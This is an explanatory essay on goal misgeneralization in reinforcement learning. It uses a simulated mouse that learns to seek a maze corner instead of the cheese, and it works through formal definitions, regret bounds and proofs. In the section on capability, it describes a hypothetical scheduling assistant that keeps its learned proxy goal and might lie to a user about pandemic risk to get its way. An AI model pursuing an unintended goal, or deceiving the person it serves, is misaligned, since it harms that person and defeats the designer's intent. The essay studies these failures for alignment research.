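# How learned policies behave when training environments fail to separate intended goals from proxies

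## What is the problem when training levels fit two goals at once?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for useful ones, and the training procedure adjusts the program to collect more reward. Suppose a designer uses this method to train a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. The walls and the mouse's starting square vary between mazes, but the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner. After enough practice, the mouse reaches the cheese quickly, even in mazes it has never seen. The designer then moves the cheese to the other side of the maze.

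When the cheese is no longer in the top-left corner, the mouse may go to the cheese, or it may run to the corner without a wrong turn and stay there with nothing to eat. Little in its training rules out the second outcome, because while the cheese was in the corner, going to the cheese and going to the corner took the same moves and earned the same reward. Going to the cheese is the *intended goal*, the one the designer wants and rewards (some papers call it the true goal). Going to the corner is a *proxy goal*, one that favors similar behavior in most of the training mazes but not in some others. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built this maze for *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* to study the second outcome, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. The mouse keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designer did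 not intend, even though every reward it received in training was correct.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the learner and decision maker the *agent*, and everything it interacts with the *environment*. Here the agent is the program that picks the mouse's moves, which we can simply call the mouse. The environment is the maze, including its walls, cheese and rules of movement.

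At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation, the *state*, and chooses an *action*. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a 13-by-13 grid, and the state is a complete map of it in three layers, which mark the walls, the mouse and the cheese. The actions are up, left, down and right, and a move into a wall has no effect. Because the state always includes the position of the cheese, missing information is not the reason if the mouse runs to an empty corner.

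After each action, the agent receives a number called the *reward*, which is 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise. Sutton and Barto treat the reward calculation as part of the environment because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. An *episode* is one attempt at a maze. It ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or after 128 steps, whichever comes first.

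The mouse acts according to its *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes this policy. If low reward follows an action, training may shift the policy toward another action in that state.

A policy's *return* for an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1. If the shortest path to the cheese is d steps long, the best possible return is γ^(d−1). With γ = 0.9, a path of ten steps earns about 0.39 and a path of twenty steps about 0.14, while a mouse that never finds the cheese earns 0. Detours therefore lower the return, and the best policy takes a shortest path. When the policy or the maze involves chance, the policy's *value* in that maze is its expected return.

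A *level* is one maze in which the layout of the walls, the mouse's starting square and the position of the cheese are all fixed. The mouse trains on many levels, and the designers hope it will also do well on levels it has not seen.

Suppose one policy always follows a shortest path to the cheese and another always follows a shortest path to the top-left corner. In a level with the cheese in that corner, the two can make the same moves and earn the same return. The training procedure uses only the rewards, so it cannot distinguish the policies when their rewards are equal, even with a million more levels of this kind. If a few training levels have the cheese elsewhere, the corner-seeking policy loses reward in those levels, but its average over all the levels hardly drops.

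Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stress that training on a reward does not guarantee a policy that pursues that reward rather than some proxy for it. The usual way of describing reinforcement learning can hide this. Sutton and Barto write that the agent's sole objective is to maximize its total reward, which is a fair description of the problem the designer sets but a poor guide to the policy that training produces. Rewards no longer change the policy once training is over, so a corner-seeking mouse will keep visiting empty corners.

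More variety in the mazes does not necessarily help. Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy needs varied training levels to acquire robust abilities, since otherwise it tends to memorize simple sequences of actions. The mouse has to learn to navigate because the walls vary, but the cheese is almost always in the same place, so the mouse need not learn that the cheese is the goal.

### Getting lost, learning from a wrong reward, and learning a wrong goal from a right one

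A mouse can miss the cheese for quite different reasons, and two of them are easy to confuse with goal misgeneralization.

A mouse may fail in a new maze because it lacks the ability to navigate it. If it has practiced in only a handful of mazes, it may know only a few fixed sequences of turns, so it bumps into walls or circles in a dead end without heading anywhere in particular. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability generalization.

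The designer may instead have written the wrong reward. A designer who notices that the cheese is always in the top-left corner might find it convenient to reward the mouse for reaching that square, without checking for cheese. When the cheese moves, the mouse still goes to the corner, because that is what earned it rewards. Such a reward is *misspecified*, and researchers call it *specification gaming* when a system exploits one. Sutton and Barto warn that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished". They say a program that learns chess should get its reward for winning, not for taking pieces.

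In goal misgeneralization, the designer rewards the right thing. The mouse earned its point only for cheese. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from specification gaming, where the feedback is incorrect. Here the feedback is only underspecified, because several goals are consistent with it.

A mouse with a misspecified reward and a mouse with a misgeneralized goal both run to the empty corner, so they look the same from their behavior. The two can be told apart by checking what reward the function gives for standing in that corner when the cheese is elsewhere. If it gives 1, the reward was wrong, and if it gives 0, the reward was right but the mouse learned a different goal from it. A designer can fix the first problem by rewriting the reward, but not the second.

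Shah and colleagues describe both problems with a scheme from earlier work that distinguishes the objective the designers want, the objective they train on, and the objective that best describes the resulting behavior. A mismatch between the first two is a misspecified reward, or a failure of *outer alignment*, and a mismatch between the last two is goal misgeneralization, or a failure of *inner alignment*. A system can have both mismatches, and Shah and colleagues advise designers to get the reward right before they worry about how it generalizes.

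The border with plain inability is less sharp. A mouse might reliably find routes up and to the left but get lost going the other way. When the cheese is at the bottom right, it ends up in the corner, but it could not have reached the cheese anyway. Shah and colleagues would count this as a failure of ability. They require the system to be capable of the intended goal in the new situation. Their provisional test is that it should need only a little extra tuning to perform the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Langosco and colleagues set no such condition. They require only that the agent earn little reward in the new environment while still acting in a goal-directed way. The stricter version seems more useful because it picks out the cases in which only the goal went wrong.

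### Why it can be worse to keep the abilities

In the bare maze, a lost mouse does about as badly as one sitting in the corner, since neither usually gets the cheese. The lost mouse may even do better, because it will sometimes find the cheese by chance.

But if the new mazes have a trap in the top-left corner, a mouse that wanders about will seldom step on it, while a corner-seeking mouse will take the shortest path to it every time. Langosco and colleagues explain more generally that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable agent risks only accidents. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated world that had learned to follow a partner. It kept following when the partner led it astray, and did far worse than if it had moved at random.

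Making the mouse better at mazes can therefore make the problem worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a warning from Ngo and colleagues that techniques which make abilities more robust, without also securing the intended goal, could leave a system more capable of pursuing the wrong one.

Goal misgeneralization is also harder to notice before an agent is put to use. A mouse that cannot find its way will usually fail during testing, but a corner-seeking mouse gets excellent scores as long as the test mazes resemble the training mazes. The main practical concern in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is that agents may perform well in training and evaluation and then behave unexpectedly in use.

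Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI system that learns to arrange a woman's social engagements before the COVID-19 pandemic. She likes to meet her friends over dinner, so it books restaurants. The goals "arrange meetings where she prefers" and "arrange meetings in restaurants" fit her past behavior equally well. When the pandemic comes, she wants video calls instead. A system with the second goal would still book tables, and if it were good at conversation, it might try to persuade her to go, even by telling her falsehoods about the risk. A system that had stopped working would do her much less harm. Designers are unlikely to think of every condition that stays constant during training, as the absence of a pandemic did here.

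### Where the idea comes from

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the distinction to AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in February 2018 separated *benign* failures of generalization, in which a system does not cope with a new situation, from *malign* ones, in which it capably pursues an unintended objective. In September 2019, Evan Hubinger and Matthew Barnett each proposed an experiment. Hubinger suggested training an agent on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then moving the arrow to see which of the two the agent would head for. He meant the exit to be the intended goal and the arrow the proxy, but the training mazes would be equally consistent with the opposite. Barnett proposed a maze with keys and chests, in which the agent earns reward only for opening chests and each chest uses up a key. Chests are plentiful and keys scarce during training. These proportions are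 then reversed to test whether the agent keeps gathering keys it has no use for.

Langosco and colleagues turned both ideas into working experiments in 2022. They put the cheese in the top-right corner, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues later put it in the top-left. Langosco and colleagues first used the term "objective robustness failure", then adopted "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues, whose own paper appeared the same year. The core of the definition has hardly changed since. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still defines goal misgeneralization as pursuing a wrong goal on new inputs while remaining robustly capable on them.

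### What it means to say that a mouse pursues a goal

None of these definitions of a goal requires the mouse to have an internal representation of the corner or a desire to reach it. Langosco and colleagues use "behavioral objective" to mean the reward that the agent appears to optimize, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that a policy behaves "as if" it were pursuing the proxy goal. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that they require neither a representation nor a desire. They draw on the *intentional stance*, a philosophical approach that explains what a system does by treating it as though it had aims. A system's behavior is consistent with a goal in some setting if it performs the corresponding task well there.

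Hubinger and colleagues describe a stronger hypothesis, *mesa-optimization*, in which the trained system contains its own search procedure for actions that score well on an objective represented inside it. Shah and colleagues treat this as a special form of goal misgeneralization. The mouse might work that way, but it might equally well reach the corner through a large set of learned reactions to walls and openings, and its behavior would still count as goal misgeneralization.

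If a goal is defined by behavior, anyone can check it from outside by moving the cheese and watching the mouse, but behavior seldom singles out one goal. A mouse that ends up in the corner may be following "go to the corner" or "get as far up and to the left as the walls allow", and in most mazes the two look the same. Langosco and colleagues accept this ambiguity for their own agents and hold that it is enough to show that some plausible proxy explains what the agent does. The same reasoning applies to the training levels. While the cheese lies in the corner, the mouse's behavior is consistent with seeking either the cheese or the corner. On this account, there is no further fact about which of the two it was "really" after, only about what it will do in a level where the two goals call for different moves.

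## How is it stated precisely that a level cannot separate a goal from its proxy?

Whether two goals call for different moves in a maze depends on which policies are best for each goal in that maze. Stating this precisely requires a model that covers many mazes and lets the goal change while the mazes stay the same.

### One model for many mazes

The usual model of a single task is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has states, actions, a starting distribution, transition probabilities and a reward function, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add free parameters to this model and take the reward out. They call the result an *underspecified Markov decision process* (UMDP) and write it as a list of five parts, ⟨Θ, A, S, I, T⟩:

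- Θ (theta) is the set of levels, and θ stands for a single one. In the cheese maze, the mouse's starting square and the cheese's square must differ and be free of walls, but there need not be an open path between them.
- A is the set of actions, here the four moves.
- S is the set of states.
- I gives the starting distribution for each level. In the maze it puts all its probability on one state, with the mouse on its starting square.
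- T gives the probability of each next state, given the level, the current state and the action. The same move can succeed in one level and fail in another that has a wall there.

Fixing θ leaves an ordinary MDP without a reward. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state. The intended goal, R, gives a reward of 1 for the step on which the mouse collects the cheese. The proxy goal, R̃ (R-tilde), gives a reward of 1 for the mouse's first step into the top-left corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues keep rewards out of the UMDP so that they can compare several goals in the same mazes. They never train on R̃ and use it only to describe what a policy does.

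The UMDP is similar to an older model, the *contextual MDP*. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives the example of diabetes patients, whose blood sugar behaves differently depending on age and gender. These features, called the context, stay constant while a patient is under observation, so a separate transition table for each context is more compact than one large model that includes them in the state. In the general form used in *Reward-Machine-Guided, Self-Paced Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the context can also change the starting distribution and the reward, so a contextual MDP can describe a collection of very different tasks. A UMDP with a single reward function is closer to the special case in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023), where the dynamics vary and the reward function does not. Goal misgeneralization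 needs this restriction because if every maze had its own reward function, there would be no single intended goal for the mouse to get wrong.

The UMDP derives directly from the underspecified *partially observable* MDP, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) defined in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. In that model, the agent receives observations instead of states, so it may not see everything. The model includes the reward, and its parameters may change at every time step, as when a simulated robot is pushed differently at each step. In the later version in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024), each θ specifies one level, and the policy chooses its action based on everything it has observed and done so far. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that adding θ to the observations turns the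 model into a contextual MDP. The cheese maze is already a contextual MDP because the mouse always sees the full map.

### Value, returns across levels, and regret

In a UMDP, the action probabilities of a policy π depend on both the level and the state. In symbols, its value in a level is:

V_R(π; θ) = E[R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …]

Training and deployment involve many levels, so the model also includes a *level distribution* Λ (lambda), which gives how often each level comes up. V_R(π; Λ) is the policy's average value over that distribution.

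This average can be nearly the same for two policies whose returns differ in some levels. Suppose γ is 0.9, the mouse always starts ten steps from the cheese and ten steps from the corner, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 levels out of 100. A cheese-seeking policy earns a return of 0.387 in every level. A corner-seeking policy that stays in the corner earns 0.387 in 99 levels and zero in the other. Their averages, 0.387 and 0.383, are hard to tell apart, but the distributions of returns are easy to distinguish because only the corner-seeking policy's has any mass at zero.

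A return of zero is not always the policy's fault, since some mazes have no route to the cheese. *Regret* takes this into account by comparing a policy with the best that any policy could do in the same level:

G_R(π; θ) = max V_R(π′; θ) − V_R(π; θ), with the maximum over all policies π′

Every policy has zero regret in a maze with no route to the cheese. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0.387 in the one maze in a hundred where it doesn't reach the cheese.

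Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy's average regret over a distribution of levels equals the gap between its average value and the best average value any single policy can reach. This holds because the policy sees the level. Its behavior on one level therefore does not constrain its behavior on another, so a single policy can be optimal on every level.

The equality fails when the level is hidden. Suppose the cheese is five steps to the left in one maze and five steps to the right in another, the two mazes are equally common, and the mouse cannot see the cheese. Its best policy is to pick a side and turn back if it finds nothing. It then reaches the cheese after five steps in one maze and fifteen in the other. Its returns are 0.66 and 0.23, although 0.66 was possible in both. Its average regret is about 0.21, and no policy can lower it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this *irreducible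 regret*. A mouse with a full map has no irreducible regret, so any regret it has in the cheese maze comes from its policy.

### A one-sided relation between two sets of policies

Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify each level by how the set of policies optimal for the intended goal relates to the set optimal for the proxy goal.

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. In symbols, with Opt for the set of optimal policies:

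Opt(R̃, θ) ⊆ Opt(R, θ)

A level is *C-distinguishing*, for a number C of zero or more, if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has regret greater than C under the intended goal. A level cannot separate the two goals if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has zero regret under the intended goal. If C is zero, every level falls into one of these two classes. If C is larger, some levels fall into neither, because at least one proxy-optimal policy has positive regret there but none has regret greater than C.

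In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, but the reverse need not hold. A mouse that pursues the corner perfectly loses no reward in such a level. A cheese-seeking mouse may score badly as a corner-seeker, but this has no effect on training, which rewards only the intended goal.

Four mazes show how this works. The mouse starts ten steps from the corner in all of them, and γ is again 0.9.

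If the cheese is in the corner and the path to it is open, every shortest path to the corner is also a shortest path to the cheese, so the two goals have the same optimal policies and the level is non-distinguishing. The level is also non-distinguishing if walls seal off the corner with the cheese inside, because every policy then earns zero under both goals.

Suppose the cheese is now six steps away in the opposite direction, and both places are open. A cheese-seeking mouse can earn 0.59. A mouse that is optimal for the corner must go there first, but what it does afterwards doesn't affect its proxy score. It may stay in the corner and earn nothing, or walk the sixteen steps back to the cheese and earn about 0.07. Because it may earn nothing, the level is C-distinguishing for every C below 0.59. If the cheese were on the way to the corner, a mouse that was optimal for the corner would have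 to walk around it, since collecting the cheese ends the episode.

In the third maze, walls surround the cheese and the corner is open. The mouse cannot get any reward under the intended goal, so every policy is optimal for that goal, including the one that runs to the corner. The level is therefore non-distinguishing, even though the cheese is far from the corner. Adding a thousand such mazes to training would teach the mouse nothing about the cheese.

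In the fourth maze, the cheese is six steps away and walls seal off the corner. Every policy is optimal for the *proxy*, because none can earn proxy reward. One of these policies stays still and never gets the cheese, so the level is C-distinguishing for every C below 0.59. Another goes straight to the cheese. The category's full name is "*possibly* proxy C-distinguishing" because a level like this penalizes some policies that are optimal for the proxy and not others.

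This last case shows a weakness in the classification. A mouse that goes to the corner whenever it can, and to the cheese otherwise, loses nothing in the fourth maze, so practice there would not train it to stop preferring the corner. Such mazes are not rare. To generate levels that are mostly distinguishing, Abdel Sadek and colleagues make each square a wall with a probability of 25% and then place the cheese and the mouse at random on free squares. The corner itself is a wall in a quarter of these levels, and both squares next to it are walls in roughly another 5%, so the mouse cannot reach the corner in about three levels out of ten. They count a level as distinguishing if the cheese is away from the corner, a check they describe as approximately correct. They note that the cheese is sometimes unreachable, which makes the effective share of distinguishing levels a little lower than the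 stated one. Mazes like the fourth are a further reason to read the stated share as an upper estimate of how much training favors cheese over corners.

### From training levels to deployment levels

Goal misgeneralization requires both a proxy goal and a change in the mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this change a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*. A share α of the levels in the training distribution is C-distinguishing, and this rises to a larger share β in the deployment distribution. All other levels in both distributions are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one. The mouse then sees almost no mazes during training where going to the corner is the wrong behavior, but almost all the mazes it sees in deployment are of this kind.

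C affects which levels this description covers. With γ at 0.9 and C at 0.3, an open maze with the cheese away from the corner is C-distinguishing only if the cheese is at most twelve steps from the start. At thirteen steps the best possible return is 0.28, so even a mouse that gets nothing loses less than 0.3. Such a maze is not non-distinguishing either, so the definition excludes it from both distributions. A smaller C includes more levels but gives a weaker guarantee about how badly a corner-seeking mouse will do in them.

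The setting assumes that the designer can train on distinguishing levels once something has found them, and that the reward is correct in those levels. The designer does not need to know what the proxy goal is or which levels are distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that the reward may be wrong in practice, since a reward function is most likely to contain mistakes in unusual situations that its designer did not think about. In the maze, the reward is easy to get right, because the intended goal is to reach the cheese wherever it is.

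### A two-sided definition

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* sets a stricter condition, *goal-environment ambiguity*. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both have exactly the same set of optimal policies under every distribution available in training. Each set must contain the other, where Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask for containment in one direction only. The four mazes sort as follows:

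| Maze | Is every corner-optimal policy cheese-optimal? | Is every cheese-optimal policy corner-optimal? | One-sided definition | Two-sided definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Yes | Yes | Non-distinguishing | Ambiguous |
| Cheese elsewhere, both reachable | No | No | Distinguishing | Not ambiguous |
| Cheese unreachable, corner reachable | Yes | No | Non-distinguishing | Not ambiguous |
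| Corner unreachable, cheese reachable | No | Yes | Distinguishing | Not ambiguous |

The definitions differ on mazes where the mouse cannot reach the cheese. Sitting still in such a maze is optimal for the cheese goal but not for the corner goal. The two goals therefore have different sets of optimal policies, so the maze is not ambiguous under a definition that compares those sets, even though training on it favors neither goal. When the policy observes the level, one such maze makes the whole training distribution unambiguous, however rarely it appears.

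The one-sided definition is therefore better for studying what training can teach. It would also be enough for the proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training in an ambiguous environment may produce goal misgeneralization. That proof uses the fact that an agent that is optimal for the proxy everywhere is also optimal for the training goal on the training distributions, but it never uses the reverse.

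The two papers also differ on how much the goals must diverge after training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls a proxy goal *substantially divergent* if, under some distribution, all policies that are optimal for it do very badly at the intended goal. Being C-distinguishing requires only one such policy, though it quantifies the loss. The maze with the sealed corner meets only the weaker requirement, because going to the cheese is among the proxy-optimal policies there. When both places are open and the cheese is far from the corner, the maze meets both requirements.

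### Which differences between reward functions matter

The maze with unreachable cheese is useless to a trainer, but an observer can learn something from it. If the mouse sits still there, the observer can conclude that it is not seeking the corner. Inferring a reward function from behavior is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and researchers in that field have long known that the answer is seldom unique. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward function *partially identifiable* when several candidates would fit even infinite data equally well. This ambiguity is a problem only if the candidates lead to different results in the intended use. If they all have the same optimal policies wherever the agent will act, it doesn't matter which is right.

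Some changes to a reward function pass this test everywhere. Doubling every reward is one, since it only changes the units. Another is *potential-based shaping*. Choose any function Φ (phi) that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states that end the episode, and add a bonus to every step:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding these bonuses never changes which policies are optimal, a result that Skalse and colleagues restate and extend. This is because the bonuses cancel. Each step adds γΦ for the state it reaches, and the next step, discounted by one more factor of γ, subtracts the same amount. Over a whole episode only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions.

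Shaping can look like a proxy goal even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. Let Φ be minus the number of steps to the corner. A mouse ten steps away gets a bonus of 1.9 for a step toward the corner, 1.0 for bumping into a wall and 0.1 for a step away. If there is no time limit, the discounted bonuses add up to exactly 10 whether the mouse goes to the corner, goes to the cheese or stands still forever, so the best policy in every maze is still to fetch the cheese. A reward function that gives a bonus for approaching the corner therefore need not be a proxy goal in the harmful sense. Finding out whether it is one requires comparing optimal policies rather than reading the reward function.

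Adding the same constant to every reward is also harmless if episodes never end, but not in the cheese maze, where collecting the cheese ends the episode and its rewards. With γ at 0.9 and no time limit, a bonus of more than 1/9 per step would give the agent a higher return for avoiding the cheese than for eating it.

Ambiguities are harmful when they stay hidden in some environments and show up in others. When the cheese is always in the corner, R and R̃ give the same reward for every possible step and differ only on impossible ones, such as stepping onto cheese in the middle of the maze. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Many kinds of data determine only the *expected* reward of each action under the dynamics of the training environment. If the dynamics differ in deployment, a reward function that fits such data perfectly can assign any value to the actions whose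 effects have changed. The theorem applies to rewards that depend on the next state, as R and R̃ both do.

More environments can remove this kind of ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish *representational* ambiguity, which no environment can resolve because the candidates lead to the same behavior everywhere, from *experimental* ambiguity, which remains only because the observer has not tried the right environment. In their model each state has its own reward and episodes do not end, and the representational kind consists of changes of scale and added constants. (A reward function that is constant everywhere can never be ruled out either, since it makes all behavior optimal.)

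Their example is also a maze, in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square y is slightly rewarding too and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. Observing the agent in one wall layout is not enough to tell which is true. After the experimenter moves the walls, the agent prefers y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four, which shows that y is rewarding and roughly how much.

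An experimenter who can choose any transitions needs few environments to estimate an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh first find the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states. Each environment tests many pairs at once and halves the number of candidates. They then have the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. The number of environments grows with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For a hundred states and an error of one percent, about twenty would be enough. A single environment gives a much less accurate estimate. On grids where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing, their best estimate from one maze was off by more than 5 on some square.

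*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that favor better actions but choose partly at random. Watching such an agent in sufficiently different environments reveals its reward function up to a constant.

A designer who trains a mouse has the reverse task of shaping a policy for a known reward, but depends on the choice of environments in the same way. Amin and Singh note that an experimenter with a restricted set of environments can do no better than try all of them. The same limit applies to a designer who can move the walls but not the cheese.

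These comparisons all concern exactly optimal policies, but training often falls short of optimality. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies, not just the optimal ones. Scaling and shaping preserve the ranking because they change every policy's value in the same way. Other changes keep the same policies optimal but reorder the rest, so a learner that reaches only a suboptimal policy could behave quite differently.

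## What does ordinary training guarantee when distinguishing levels are absent or rare?

Ordinary training, or *domain randomization*, draws levels from a fixed distribution and adjusts the policy to raise its average return over them. It rarely finds the best policy, but its limits are easiest to see if we first assume that it does and that α is zero, so every training maze has its cheese in the corner.

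### Perfect training without distinguishing levels

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a lemma about this case. It defines an agent as a map that assigns a policy to every distribution of situations, including those absent from training. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions, with respect to some goal, if its policy is optimal for that goal on each of them.

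The lemma concerns a training method that may return any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. If the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent proxy, such a method may return an agent that optimizes the proxy on some new distribution and does very badly there at the intended goal. For the mouse, the proof runs as follows:

1. Take an agent that is optimal for reaching the corner on every distribution, in training and outside it.
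2. On the training distributions, the policies that are optimal for the corner are exactly those that are optimal for the cheese. The agent therefore collects cheese as well as any agent could.
3. This makes it robustly capable in training by the designer's own standard, so the method may return it.
4. Because the proxy is substantially divergent, there is a distribution on which every corner-optimal policy does very badly at getting cheese. By step 2, this cannot be a training distribution. On it, the agent still goes to the corner.

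The agent in the proof has the wrong goal but a correct model of the world, which can include where the cheese is and what each move does.

Nearly all the weight rests on the assumption that the method may return *any* capable agent. The paper calls a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. The lemma is therefore about what developers can rule out, and has no bearing on how often the bad outcome occurs. Some methods are not indifferent. The paper's example is a method that keeps training until the agent passes a threshold of capability, but this doesn't help here, because a corner-seeking mouse passes the same threshold as a cheese-seeking one. A method escapes the lemma only if something other than the reward makes it favor cheese-seekers. (The paper's main use for the lemma is a further theorem about whether AI systems answer questions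 honestly.)

### Imperfect training with a few distinguishing levels

Now suppose that a small share α of the training mazes have the cheese elsewhere, and that training stops a little short of the best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this shortfall by assuming that training may produce any policy whose average return is within ε of the highest possible. They also scale the rewards so that every return lies between 0 and 1.

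Their first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy with all of these properties:

- Its average return in training is within ε of the best.
- It is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment.
- Its average return in deployment, under the intended goal, falls short of the best by more than βC.

We can construct the policy one level at a time. In each C-distinguishing level, we choose a proxy-optimal policy with regret above C, which exists by definition. In every other level, we choose any proxy-optimal policy. Because the mouse sees which maze it is in, we can combine these choices into one policy. This policy is optimal for the proxy in every level, which gives the second property.

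The other two follow from its regret. In non-distinguishing levels the regret is zero by definition. In a distinguishing level it is at most 1, because no return is above 1 or below 0. Average regret equals the shortfall from the best average return, so in training:

shortfall = α × (average regret on distinguishing levels) + (1 − α) × 0 ≤ α ≤ ε

In deployment, a share β of the levels is distinguishing, and each of these costs the policy more than C:

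shortfall > β × C + (1 − β) × 0 = βC

Suppose α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, and that the cheese is reachable in every maze and worth 1 however long the mouse takes. A cheese-seeking mouse scores 1 everywhere. A mouse that runs to the corner and stays there scores 1 when the cheese is in the corner and 0 otherwise. Its training average is 0.99, which is 0.01 below the best and within the tolerance of 0.02, so training may stop with this mouse. In deployment, its average is 0.1, a loss of 0.9. This is twice the 0.45 that the theorem guarantees, because the mouse loses the whole reward in each distinguishing maze, while the theorem with C = 0.5 requires only that it lose more than half.

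The condition α ≤ ε is sufficient but not necessary, because the proof allows for a loss of 1 in every distinguishing level. Discounting later rewards reduces the possible loss. In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and one distinguishing maze in a hundred, the corner-seeking mouse was 0.004 below the best average. Training with a tolerance of ε = 0.004 could therefore return this mouse, even though α = 0.01 is more than twice as large.

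### What a good training score does guarantee

The same accounting gives a bound in the other direction. If a policy is within ε of the best in training, its average regret there is at most ε. The distinguishing levels contribute α times their own average regret to this total, and the remaining levels cannot contribute a negative amount. Therefore:

average regret on the distinguishing training levels ≤ ε/α

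When the score is all or nothing, this limits how often the mouse can miss the cheese in those mazes:

| α | ε | ε/α | Share of distinguishing training mazes in which the mouse may miss the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | All |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | All |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 | Half |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 | One in ten |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | One in five |

The guarantee depends on both α, the share of mazes that are distinguishing, and ε, the shortfall remaining when training stops. If one maze in a hundred is distinguishing, a shortfall of 0.02 guarantees nothing useful, but a shortfall of at most 0.001 gives a fairly strong guarantee. Making distinguishing mazes ten times as common tightens the bound exactly as much as reducing the shortfall tenfold.

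If ε is zero and α is anything above zero, the bound is zero, so a perfectly optimized policy has no regret on the distinguishing levels it trained on. Taken literally, one distinguishing maze in a billion is enough for this guarantee, which disappears only when there are none. This jump comes from assuming perfect optimization. A real run of 10,000 mazes with α at one in 100,000 would most likely include no distinguishing maze.

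The bound also applies only to the distinguishing levels that training can produce. If the cheese is always in the bottom-right corner of these levels, a perfectly optimized mouse may fetch it from there and still ignore it in the middle of the maze, because the mouse sees which level it is in.

The guarantee carries over to deployment if deployment draws each kind of level in the same way as training but draws distinguishing levels more often. The shortfall can then grow by a factor of at most β/α. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.9, this factor is 90, and the corner-seeking mouse reaches it exactly, since its shortfall grows from 0.01 to 0.9. To keep the shortfall in deployment below 0.1, a designer would have to get the training shortfall down to about 0.001.

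All this assumes that the mouse sees the whole maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that when it doesn't, irreducible regret, the part that no single policy can avoid, must be added to the shortfall. The bound on the distinguishing levels becomes (ε + irreducible regret)/α, which can be large even when ε is zero. Suppose a mouse cannot see the cheese, which lies ten steps away in the corner in 99% of mazes and six steps away in the opposite direction in the rest. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to try the corner first and turn back if it is empty. In the rare maze, this mouse reaches the cheese after 26 steps instead of six and has a regret of 0.52. It has the right goal and has made no mistake, although running to an empty corner would be evidence of a wrong goal in a mouse that could see the cheese.

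### Possible is not the same as likely

The theorem shows that training may return a bad policy. A cheese-seeking policy is always a possible result too, and the theorem does not give the probability of either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that they characterize the possibility of goal misgeneralization without modeling *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well.

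The limit is serious because the same argument allows much stranger policies. A mouse that fetches cheese from the corner, but walks in circles whenever the cheese is anywhere else, also loses at most α in training. Approximate optimization leaves behavior unconstrained on any set of levels whose total probability is ε or less, and pursuing the proxy is only one possible behavior on those levels. Corner-seeking is a more plausible danger than walking in circles because a single simple rule covers almost all of the training mazes, but that is a claim about how networks learn, which the proof does not address. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) partly fill this gap in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* by proving that an idealized learner can prefer a simpler policy with higher regret while its data are limited.

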